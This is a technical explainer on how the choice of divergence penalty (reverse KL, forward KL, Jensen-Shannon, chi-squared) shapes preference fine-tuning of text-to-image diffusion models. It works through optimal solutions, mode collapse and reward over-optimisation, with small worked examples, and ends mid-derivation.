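# Choosing the divergence penalty when diffusion models are trained on human preferences

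## Diffusion models, preference data and the reference model

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Pretraining on very large collections of captioned images makes them broadly capable, but some faults persist, such as miscounting objects or giving them the wrong colours. Developers therefore often train them a second time, more briefly, on human judgements about which of two pictures is better. During this second stage, they usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalise the trained model for differing from it. The penalty requires a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Nearly everyone uses the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, following earlier practice with language models. Other measures could be used instead, and they would penalise differences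 from the reference model in different ways.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the training method that most later work follows. Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) is added to a clean image x₀ in T small steps, with T = 1000 in the paper, until x_T is almost pure noise. The noisy image xₜ at any step is a weighted sum of x₀ and one draw of noise, so training can pick a random step and compute xₜ directly. The network receives xₜ and the step number and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction.

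Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler draws x_T from a standard Gaussian. At each step the network predicts the noise, a fixed formula converts the prediction into the mean of a new Gaussian, and the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image from it:

p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = N(μ_θ(xₜ, t, c), σₜ² I)

Here c is the prompt, θ is the network's weights, and σₜ² I means independent noise of variance σₜ² in every coordinate. Ho and colleagues set the variances in advance and trained only the means. Two models with the same noise schedule can then differ only in their means, which makes a divergence between them computable.

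Text-to-image systems add latents and guidance to the basic diffusion process. Stable Diffusion, the open model family used in much of the work on this topic, runs the process on latents, which are compressed arrays that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, write the guided noise prediction as w times the prediction with the prompt plus (1 − w) times the prediction without it, where w is at least 1.

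The whole sequence from x_T to x₀ is a path. A path's probability is easy to compute: multiply the probability of the starting noise by the T Gaussian densities along the way. The probability of the finished image is another matter, because a great many paths end at the same picture and all of them count:

p_θ(x₀ | c) = ∫ p_θ(x₀, x₁, …, x_T | c) dx₁ … dx_T

In Stable Diffusion 1.5 each latent holds 16,384 numbers, so for a thousand-step path this integral runs over some 16 million dimensions. A language model needs no such integral, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Wallace, Dang and colleagues, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, call the integral the main obstacle to carrying preference training over from text to images. Comparing models along paths avoids it but requires some bounds and approximations.

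### Preference pairs and reward models

People struggle to score images or texts consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in early experiments with text, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons worked almost as well as absolute scores. Preference data therefore usually consists of pairs of images for the same prompt, with one image marked as preferred. The best-known collection is Pick-a-Pic, which gathered prompts and choices from users of a web application. Wallace and colleagues trained on its second version. After they removed ties, which made up about 12% of the data, they had 851,293 pairs for 58,960 different prompts.

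The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It supposes that every image has a rating r(c, x₀) for its prompt, and that the gap between two ratings determines how often people choose one over the other:

P(winner preferred to loser) = σ(r(c, winner) − r(c, loser)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two items have equal ratings, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-rated item a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same model another way: each rating receives random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and the item with the higher total is preferred. Because only the gap matters, any quantity that depends on the prompt alone adds the same amount to both ratings and cancels. The training losses rely heavily on this cancellation.

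A reward model is a network trained on preference pairs to learn the r that makes the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula allows for noise in people's choices but not for lasting differences in taste, because it gives each image a single rating. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, noting that the most common preference in their data is for energetic, dramatic pictures, while some people would rather have quieter ones.

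### Reward minus penalty

With a reward in hand, the objective is

maximise E[r(c, x₀)] − β D(p_θ, p_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over images that the trained model generates, p_ref is the reference model, D is some divergence and β is the penalty strength. With β at zero, the best possible model would produce nothing except the highest-scoring image for each prompt. A very large β pins the model to the reference.

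Why pay for closeness at all? One reason is over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that pushes its score high enough ends up exploiting the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. They trained other reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then optimised language models against these imitations. The score from the stand-in rose at first and later fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the curve

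d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and every further step away from the start makes the outputs worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods with no separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the KL divergence as a budget and asks how large it should be, given the number of comparisons behind the reward model.

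These findings show that distance from the reference is worth monitoring, but they are weaker support for penalizing it. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the stand-in's score at any given distance did not measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, and their training algorithm already restrains the model by limiting how much it changes at each update. All of these measurements concern text.

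The other reason is that the reward measures only part of what makes an output good. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers to judge style, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also wanted it to preserve variety and to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. Fan and colleagues similarly argue that an image model trained on reward alone may lose the "skill" of the pretrained model. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on reward-weighted examples improved the match with the prompt but often made pictures over-saturated or less photographic. A penalty does not always prevent this kind of loss. When Wallace and colleagues ranked their training pairs with a predictor of visual appeal that ignores the prompt, the resulting model produced more appealing images but lost some of its match to the text, even with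 the penalty.

### The family of f-divergences

The usual candidates for D belong to one family. For any output, take the density ratio

u = p_θ(output) / p_ref(output)

so that u = 1 means no change and u = 10 means that the trained model produces the output ten times as readily as the reference. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average it over the reference model's outputs:

D_f(p_θ, p_ref) = E_ref[f(u)]

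The average of u under the reference is always 1, so convexity guarantees that the result is never negative. Wang and colleagues list these choices of f, with the derivative f′ that later appears in the training losses:

| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (α = 0) | u log u | log u + 1 |
| α-divergence (0 < α < 1) | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α)) / α |
| Forward KL (α = 1) | −log u | −1/u |
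| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | u log(2u/(u+1)) + log(2/(u+1)) | log(2u/(u+1)) |

Adding a multiple of (u − 1) to f shifts f′ by a constant but doesn't change the divergence, because the added term averages to zero. The α-family therefore gives the reverse KL divergence as α goes to 0, even though its derivative tends to log u and the table's reverse KL row has log u + 1.

The same freedom lets us compare the penalties fairly by shifting every f to have zero slope at u = 1. Per unit of reference probability, the penalty for outputs that become ten times likelier is then about 14.0 under reverse KL, 6.7 under forward KL and 4.3 under JS. For outputs that become ten times rarer, the penalties are 0.67, 1.40 and 0.43, respectively. If the trained model stops producing an output altogether, the penalty is 1 under reverse KL, infinite under forward KL and log 2 (about 0.69) under JS.

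The f in the table's JS row gives twice the textbook JS divergence. The textbook version adds half of KL(p_θ || m) to half of KL(p_ref || m), where m is the average of the two distributions. The f in the table omits the halves, so its maximum is 2 log 2, about 1.39, rather than log 2, about 0.69. A penalty strength of 1 with this f therefore equals a strength of 2 with the textbook definition. The discrepancy is easy to miss. For example, *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) prints the textbook formula and the doubled f side by side in one row of a table.

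The names of the KL divergences also cause confusion. As a penalty, reverse KL means KL(p_θ || p_ref), the average of log u over the trained model's outputs. Forward KL means KL(p_ref || p_θ), with the average over the reference's outputs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), on training language models for mathematics, uses the terms this way. Nowozin and colleagues use the same two functions as the table, calling u log u "KL" and −log u "reverse KL", but they put the data in the first slot and the model in the second. Their "KL" is therefore a forward KL in the sense used here. Checking which distribution the average runs over is safer than relying on the name.

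### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Writers commonly call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", a mode being a peak of a distribution. The terms come from fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks, where the curve cannot match both.

Forward KL averages over the two-peaked distribution, so it heavily penalises a bell curve that gives either peak too little probability. The best fit matches the overall mean and variance. Suppose the peaks carry equal weight, lie 6 units apart and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.8. The forward KL fit then has a standard deviation of about 3.1 and is centred halfway between the peaks, where the original distribution has almost no probability. Reverse KL averages over the bell curve. It heavily penalises probability placed between the peaks but does not directly penalise missing a peak, so the best fit concentrates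 on one of them.

At least, it does so when the peaks are far enough apart. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, ran exactly this example. With the peaks 6 units apart, reverse KL picked one of them, the broader. With the peaks 4 apart it covered both, much as a mode-covering divergence is supposed to. The contrast can also be rather mild. Nowozin and colleagues fitted one bell curve to another mixture and found these best fits:

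| Divergence used for the fit | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.01 | 1.83 |
| JS | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| Reverse KL | 1.58 | 1.63 |

The order is the expected one, with JS in between, and reverse KL gives the narrowest curve. Nothing in these numbers looks like collapse.

Moreover, a pretrained generator does not resemble a single bell curve. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the intuition can flip when the model itself has several modes. In its example, forward KL pulls probability away from an old mode to cover the new target, while reverse KL moves one mode towards the target and leaves the old one unchanged. The exercise is also only to find the curve closest to a given distribution, whereas a penalty is one of two terms in an objective, and its effect depends on the reward it trades against.

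### How reverse KL came to image models

The KL penalty is older than preference training. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques and colleagues, 2016) started with a sequence model already trained on data and trained a new one to maximise a reward minus KL(new model || old model), an idea from control theory. Ziegler and colleagues, who credit Jaques and colleagues for the KL constraint, combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has mostly kept that form. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO depends on reverse KL because, under that penalty, the reward equals β log u plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula.

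Three methods applied reverse KL to diffusion models. One of them, DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to raise a reward model's score on images that Stable Diffusion generated during training. Fan and colleagues wanted to penalise the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images, but they could not compute it, so they used an upper bound that adds up the divergences of the individual denoising steps. For comparison, they also built a supervised version that learned from a fixed set of the pretrained model's images and used forward KL, KL(p_ref || p_θ). Forward KL was therefore used early in this literature for training on images from the reference model.

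The other two methods adapted DPO. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) introduced D3PO in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. They estimated that plain DPO would need more than 100 gigabytes of memory to hold gradients for a path of 20 to 50 latents, so they treated each denoising step as a separate decision and applied the DPO loss to individual steps. Diffusion-DPO, from Wallace and colleagues, replaced the KL divergence between images with the KL divergence between paths and derived a loss that needs only noise-prediction errors. Human judges preferred the resulting version of Stable Diffusion XL to the original 70% of the time on one standard set of prompts. Diffusion-DPO is still a common starting point. For example, *DeDPO* (2026) builds on its loss and keeps the frozen reference model.

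None of these papers asked whether reverse KL was the right penalty for images. That question came from work on language models, where two groups had already tried other divergences. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, observe that RLHF amounts to fitting the model to a target distribution by reverse KL. Their method, f-DPG, keeps the target but changes the divergence used for the fit. In principle, every divergence leads to the same model if the model can match the target exactly, and the results differ when it cannot. They found that no divergence was best on all thirteen tasks they tested, though JS often struck a good balance. Wang and colleagues instead changed the penalty itself. Their method, f-DPO, extends DPO to the other f-divergences in the table, and they argue that reverse KL reduces diversity that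 other penalties would preserve.

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, cite both works as reasons to try the same with images. They followed the second route, using an f-divergence between paths as the penalty. They write that f-DPG, the first of the two works, showed JS often beating reverse KL by a significant margin, but the comparison in the f-DPG abstract is with forward KL. The earlier evidence for replacing reverse KL was therefore weaker than it looked, and part of it concerned the fit rather than the penalty. The question is still open. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) compares forward KL, reverse KL and JS again, in image models that generate token by token and learn from their own fresh samples.

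### The scores that comparisons rely on

Human judges are expensive, so most comparisons between penalties use automatic scores, each of which misses different things. The last column gives the average scores that Sun and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 400 prompts, before any preference training. The scores use different scales, so a gain of 0.1 means something different on each.

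| Score | What it measures | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Similarity of prompt and image according to CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions | 0.352 |
| PickScore | Predicted human choice given the prompt, learned from Pick-a-Pic | 20.9 |
| HPS v2 | Predicted human preference given the prompt, from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on a separate preference dataset | 26.9 |
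| ImageReward | Output of a reward model that learned from human assessments of images with their prompts | 0.17 |
| LAION aesthetics | Predicted average rating of visual appeal, without regard to the prompt | 5.65 |
| GenEval | Share of images in which an object detector finds the objects, counts, colours and positions that the prompt names | not measured |

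## Deciding what the penalty should do

For a given reward, reference model and β, the choice of f determines the target distribution, which is the distribution that maximizes reward minus penalty. The target is the natural place to start because it shows the effect of each penalty before accounting for the possibility that training falls short of the target or that a real network cannot represent it.

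### The best attainable model

Fix a prompt, and suppose the model could give every output x any probability p(x) at all. The problem is to choose p so as to maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p_ref(x) f(u(x)), with u(x) = p(x) / p_ref(x)

while the probabilities stay non-negative and add up to 1. Raising p(x) by a tiny amount ε adds ε r(x) to the average reward and ε β f′(u(x)) to the penalty. The derivative f′ is therefore a marginal price: it gives the cost of the next bit of probability for an output that already has density ratio u. At the optimum, moving probability from one output to another cannot bring a gain, so r − β f′(u) has the same value for every output that keeps any probability. Call that value λ. Then

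r(x) = β f′(u(x)) + λ, and so u(x) = (f′)⁻¹((r(x) − λ) / β)

Wang and colleagues proved this relation for language models, and Sun and colleagues restated it for the paths of a diffusion model. The constant λ depends on the prompt but not on the output, and is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. It has to be inside the inverse function, because applying (f′)⁻¹ to r/β and normalising afterwards is correct only for reverse KL. Under forward KL, this gives negative probabilities for positive rewards.

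If the reward depends only on the finished image, all paths that end at the same image get the same u. Penalizing paths then leads to the same optimum as penalizing finished images, although the two penalties have different values for most models reached during training.

Solving for u gives the following forms, with r_max the highest reward on offer:

| Penalty | Density ratio at the optimum | Constraint on λ |
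|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(r/β) / Z, with Z the normalising constant | none |
| α-divergence | (1 − α(r − λ)/β)^(−1/α) | λ > r_max − β/α |
| Forward KL | β / (λ − r) | λ > r_max |
| JS | 1 / (2 exp((λ − r)/β) − 1) | λ > r_max − β log 2 |

Under all four penalties, the optimal u never reaches zero, because f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches 0. Keeping a small enough probability on an output therefore always reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the reward. This holds even for reverse KL and JS, where the total penalty for dropping an output is finite. The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², has a slope of only −1 at zero. Its optimum is u = max(0, 1 + (r − λ)/β), so outputs with low enough rewards get zero probability. Total variation, half the average of |u − 1|, can also remove outputs. Its f′ takes only two values, so the reward cannot be recovered from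 u at all. Wang and colleagues exclude both divergences from their theorem for this reason.

### Three images

In a small example, a prompt has three possible images, A, B and C, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. For reverse KL with β = 1, each reference probability is multiplied by exp(r), which gives 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478, and then divided by the sum, 2.793. Forward KL and JS require a search for the λ that makes the probabilities sum to 1, which is about 2.353 for forward KL and 1.527 for JS.

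| Model | β | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| JS | 1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| JS | 2 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.38 |

JS has a reputation as a compromise between the two KLs, so its row at β = 1 looks alarming. The result can be explained by starting from the reverse KL solution, where u is 0.36 for A and 2.65 for C. Moving probability from A to C raises the reward by 2 per unit moved. Under reverse KL, the move also raises the penalty by exactly 2 per unit at that point, so there is no net gain. Under JS, with f′(u) = log(2u/(u + 1)), the penalty rises by only 1.01 per unit, so moving probability to C improves the objective until C has 81% of it.

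Most of this is a matter of scale. Close to the reference, where u is near 1, every smooth f-divergence has the same shape:

D_f ≈ ½ f″(1) E_ref[(u − 1)²]

and the optimum is approximately

u − 1 ≈ (r − average reward under the reference) / (β f″(1))

The effective strength of a penalty near the reference is thus β f″(1). Sun and colleagues give f″(u) as 1/u for reverse KL, 1/u² for forward KL, 1/u^(1+α) for the α-family and 1/(u(1 + u)) for JS. At u = 1 these are 1, 1, 1 and ½, so with the same β, JS is half as strong as either KL. Doubling β for JS makes them equal, as the last row of the table shows. The textbook JS divergence is half the size of this version, so its f″(1) is ¼.

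Comparing penalties at equal β therefore mixes the effect of their shape with the effect of their strength. A trial that held β at 1 for all three penalties would have found JS well ahead on reward, 1.75 against 1.35, but much less diverse. Weakening the reverse KL penalty would have done much the same, although someone would probably have attributed both results to the character of the JS divergence. Matching β f″(1) is an easy first correction, but it is incomplete because the approximation holds only for small changes.

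The shapes do separate once the penalty is weak enough for the model to move far. Take β = 0.2 for the KLs and 0.4 for JS, so that the strengths still match near the reference:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Forward KL | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.894 |
| JS | 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.975 |

Under reverse KL, an image's share falls exponentially with its reward gap divided by β. Under forward KL, it falls only in proportion to β, so poor images keep a noticeable share at much smaller values of β. When β is small, JS is between the two, and the extra variety that forward KL preserves consists of the images that the reward model ranks lowest. Whether that variety is a benefit depends on how far one trusts the reward model.

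### Does reverse KL cost diversity?

Under reverse KL, the target is the reference multiplied by exp(r/β), so it contains every mode in the reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof of this and concludes that a model at the optimum cannot collapse. The closed form therefore does not support the simple version of Wang and colleagues' argument, that reverse KL's mode-seeking character would make a model settle on a few kinds of output.

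That conclusion is too strong, since "not zero" can still mean "never seen". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the odds between any two outputs at the reverse KL optimum:

log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) = log(p_ref(x₁)/p_ref(x₂)) + (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β

Suppose the reference model produces two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. With a penalty weight of β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the higher-reward output becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Even a perfect optimiser would return a model with effectively one output, because that model is the optimum of the training objective.

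The same formula shows what β controls. In one of the paper's examples, one mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference, while the other has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two become equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. Above that value, the optimum puts more probability on the mode that is more common under the reference, and below it, on the mode with the higher reward. Both modes have a substantial share only when β is close to 0.13.

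Giving two outputs equal rewards does not solve the problem either, because they keep exactly the odds they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues point this out for the KLs, and it also holds for every penalty in the first table above, since u there depends on the output only through its reward. If the reference model draws doctors as men nineteen times out of twenty and the reward model scores male and female doctors equally, none of these divergences will change the ratio.

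Forward KL has a different family of optima but behaves similarly. GX-Chen and colleagues computed the solutions for both KLs over a range of β and found that each kept two high-reward modes at some settings and only one at others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for reverse KL and JS. For any share below 100%, the best option takes at least that share once the gap between the best and second-best rewards, divided by β, exceeds some finite threshold. Their options are strategies for solving mathematics problems, but the theorem concerns only probabilities and rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to concentrate to maximising average reward, with a KL term only counteracting it.

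GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments fit this account only in part. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer with either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the full reward. Across several values of β and random seeds, every run but one ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the reference model already favoured. But by their formula, equal rewards should have left the odds between 1 and 2 unchanged. Any run that settled on 2 had moved against those odds, so something in the training besides the target must have contributed. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more careful in its later conference abstract than in its first version, acknowledging that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence by which training approaches it.

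The mode-seeking argument is most likely to hold for the second of these effects. Training with a reverse KL penalty amounts to fitting the target by reverse KL, but the choice of divergence matters only if the model cannot represent the target exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues show that both forward and reverse KL recover a two-peaked target when the fitted distribution is flexible. A restricted model can only approximate the target, and the divergence determines which approximation is closest.

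*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a small example of this with five possible outputs. Three are correct and earn a reward of 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. The ideal is the reference restricted to the correct outputs, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect model gives wrong answers 7% of the time but otherwise follows the ideal proportions. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single correct output. The first is much closer to the ideal in total variation (0.07 against 0.54), but reward minus reverse KL is higher for the second whenever β is below about 0.064. Lowering β therefore makes a restricted model collapse, although it would bring an unrestricted model's solution ever closer to the ideal.

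It is hard to say how much of this carries over to image models. A large diffusion model is far more flexible than a bell curve, but it is still restricted. Each denoising step is a Gaussian whose variance training cannot change, whereas reweighting the reference's paths by reward generally gives steps that are not Gaussian. Limited capacity also does not always favour one mode, as Omura and colleagues' fit of a bell curve to two nearby peaks showed.

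Direct evidence also supports changing the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports experiments in which language models learned to solve problems with checkable answers. Training with reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while forward KL produced several. Forward KL and JS also improved the success rate of a single attempt and the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. Huang, Xu and Li, however, found that a reinforcement learning method with a KL or JS penalty collapsed late in training, just as it did with no penalty. These results are compatible if another divergence can slow the loss of diversity without preventing it. They come from text, where rewards are mostly right or wrong, so they are a reason to test the idea on images but don't show what will happen there.

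Someone whose main concern is diversity might do better to change something other than f. GX-Chen and colleagues alter the reward. They choose a threshold above which outputs count as good, pick one good output z as an anchor, and replace the reward of every good output x with

r(z) + β (log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(x))

Substituting this into the reverse KL optimum cancels p_ref(x), making all good outputs equally likely. In a test on open-ended questions, the unmodified methods produced about 3.9 distinct kinds of answer per question, while the modified ones produced 4.1 under reverse KL and 4.6 under forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward KL gain is distinguishable from noise. The method is harder to apply to diffusion models because it needs the reference model's probability for each finished image, which is the integral that nobody can compute.

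Omura and colleagues change the penalty in a way that takes it outside the f-divergence family. They split reverse KL into two parts, the model's own entropy (a measure of how spread out its outputs are) and a term that measures how improbable those outputs are under the reference. They then multiply the entropy by a separate weight w. The optimum becomes proportional to

p_ref^(1/w) · exp(r / (wβ))

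When w is above 1, outputs that the reference model rarely produces become more likely relative to common ones with the same reward. No choice of f in the earlier table can achieve this. In the researchers' language model, raising w from 1 to 1.2 increased the entropy from 1.32 to 1.72, and lowering it to 0.8 reduced the entropy to 0.98. The researchers were more interested in lower values, and scores on mathematics and coding tests were slightly better with w a little below 1.

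### Penalising large density ratios

The complaint so far has been that reverse KL leaves too little variety. A separate objection, which would need a different remedy, is that it is too weak to prevent over-optimisation.

If the reference model produces an image once in a thousand attempts and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else, that image makes up 96% of the output at the optimum under reverse KL with β = 1. The share is 90% under forward KL, 99% under JS with β doubled to match, and 1.1% under chi-squared.

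The difference comes from the marginal penalty, the amount added per unit of probability as the density ratio u grows. Under reverse KL, it rises as log u, so a thousandfold increase in u raises it by only about 7. Under forward KL and JS, it never exceeds a fixed limit. Under chi-squared, it is u − 1, so it rises linearly with the density ratio. Switching from reverse KL to JS therefore weakens protection against reward errors of this kind.

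Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a statistical reason for preferring chi-squared. A reward model learns from outputs of the reference model, so its errors are small on average there. What matters is its errors on outputs of the trained model. In simplified form, the argument converts one average into the other and applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

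E_θ|error| = E_ref[u · |error|] ≤ √(E_ref[u²]) · √(E_ref[error²])

The first factor on the right equals √(1 + 2D), where D is the chi-squared divergence with f(u) = ½(u − 1)². Keeping D small therefore limits how much the reward model's errors can distort training. KL gives no such bound, because a model can have a modest KL divergence from the reference and still make a few outputs enormously more likely.

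They also construct an example in which reverse KL fails at every value of β. The reference model produces a safe output, with reward ½, half the time. It produces two rare outputs with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of preference pairs. One has reward 1 and the other 0. There is a fair chance that the data contain neither, in which case the reward model's scores for them are arbitrary. If those scores are wrong, reverse KL with a small β puts much of the probability on the worthless output, and with a large β it stays too close to the reference to match the safe output's reward. Chi-squared limits the worthless output's probability to at most about 1/(βn), so β can be small enough to be useful.

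Pure chi-squared can drive probabilities to zero, where the relation between reward and density ratio breaks down. Huang and colleagues therefore add reverse KL back in:

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, with f′(u) = u + log u

The logarithm keeps every output's probability above zero, and the u term limits how large the density ratio can grow. If rewards span a range R, the density ratio at the optimum is at most of the order of 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for reverse KL alone. The guarantees also hold with any smaller positive weight on the KL part.

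They compared this penalty with ordinary DPO on a summarisation task, using a language model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the figures are win rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds:

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared plus KL | Reverse KL (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
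| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

DPO collapses in the lower half of the table, but these comparisons are again at equal β. The mixed penalty has f″(1) = 2, so it is twice as strong as reverse KL near the reference, and it also penalizes large ratios more steeply. A factor of two cannot account for a fall from about 50% to 0.5%, and the mixed penalty is evidently far less sensitive to a badly chosen β. At each method's best setting, though, the difference is 0.7 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. On this evidence, the chi-squared term protects against training too long or with too weak a penalty, and someone who tunes β carefully and stops early may see little benefit.

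The safeguard limits the probability of any rare image with a high reward, whether the image really is excellent or the reward model overrates it. The effect is mild for more ordinary images. With β = 1, pure chi-squared gives the three images in the earlier example probabilities of 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46, not far from those under the KL penalties. When β is below 0.7, image A has zero probability.

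Huang and colleagues designed their method for language models and tested it only on them. Sun and colleagues tabulate only the two KLs, the α-family and JS for images, but the conditions of their theorem allow the mixed version, though not pure chi-squared. The mixed version would be harder to use with diffusion models than with text because it needs u as well as log u, and the log ratio of a path is a sum over all its denoising steps. If that sum reaches 20, u is about 485 million and far outweighs everything else in the loss. Huang and colleagues prevent the overflow by clipping the difference between the two outputs' terms to a fixed range, but a preference pair beyond the limit then contributes nothing to training.

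## Computing a divergence between two diffusion models

The three-image example listed the probability of every image. For a diffusion model, the integral that gives an image's probability is intractable, so methods for these models compare denoising paths instead.

### From images to paths

The density ratio of a path is the product of its T step ratios, because both models start from the same Gaussian noise and that factor cancels. The density ratio of a finished image is the average of the path ratios over the ways in which the reference model can arrive at it:

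u(x₀) = E_ref[u(path) | x₀]

A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Averaging over the reference model's images then gives

D_f(images) ≤ D_f(paths)

for every f-divergence. Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, prove this for a model compared with its training data. The two sides are equal if both models reach any given image by the same distribution of paths.

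The KL divergence between paths can be much larger than the divergence between outputs. For example, suppose a sampler generates a single number instead of an image. It draws x₁ from a standard Gaussian, then x₀ from a Gaussian with variance s², which the reference model centres on x₁ and the trained model centres on −x₁. Both models produce the same distribution of x₀, so the divergence between outputs is zero, but the KL divergence between paths is 2/s², or 200 when s is 0.1.

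In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to path penalties because these penalise changes in how the model samples even if the images stay the same. They keep the path penalty for stability and add a second one, computed from groups of finished images. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this increased diversity by up to 29% over KL-penalised baselines with the same reward. Some of that gain may come from an added term that rewards diversity directly, rather than from addressing the gap between path and image divergence.

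The gap is zero if both models exactly reverse the noising process, because the paths leading to a given image then have the same distribution under both models, that of the noising process. It is also zero at the optimum of the path objective, where u depends only on the finished image. Neither condition has to hold during training.

### The KL divergence splits into steps

Any f-divergence between paths gives an upper bound, but KL has a further convenience. The logarithm turns the product of step ratios into a sum, so

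KL(p_θ || p_ref) over paths = Σₜ E[ KL( p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) || p_ref(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ) ]

with each xₜ taken from the trained model's own paths. This is the chain rule for KL, and *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) builds its training objective on it. To estimate the left side, one runs the sampler, evaluates both networks at every noisy image along the way and adds up the step KLs.

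Each step compares two Gaussians with the same variance σₜ² and different means. Their log density ratio at a point x is

( ||x − μ_ref||² − ||x − μ_θ||² ) / (2σₜ²)

If the trained model draws x, then x = μ_θ + σₜz with z standard Gaussian noise. Substituting this and expanding the squares leaves

||μ_θ − μ_ref||² / (2σₜ²) + z · (μ_θ − μ_ref) / σₜ

The second term averages to zero, so the step KL is

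m = ||μ_θ − μ_ref||² / (2σₜ²)

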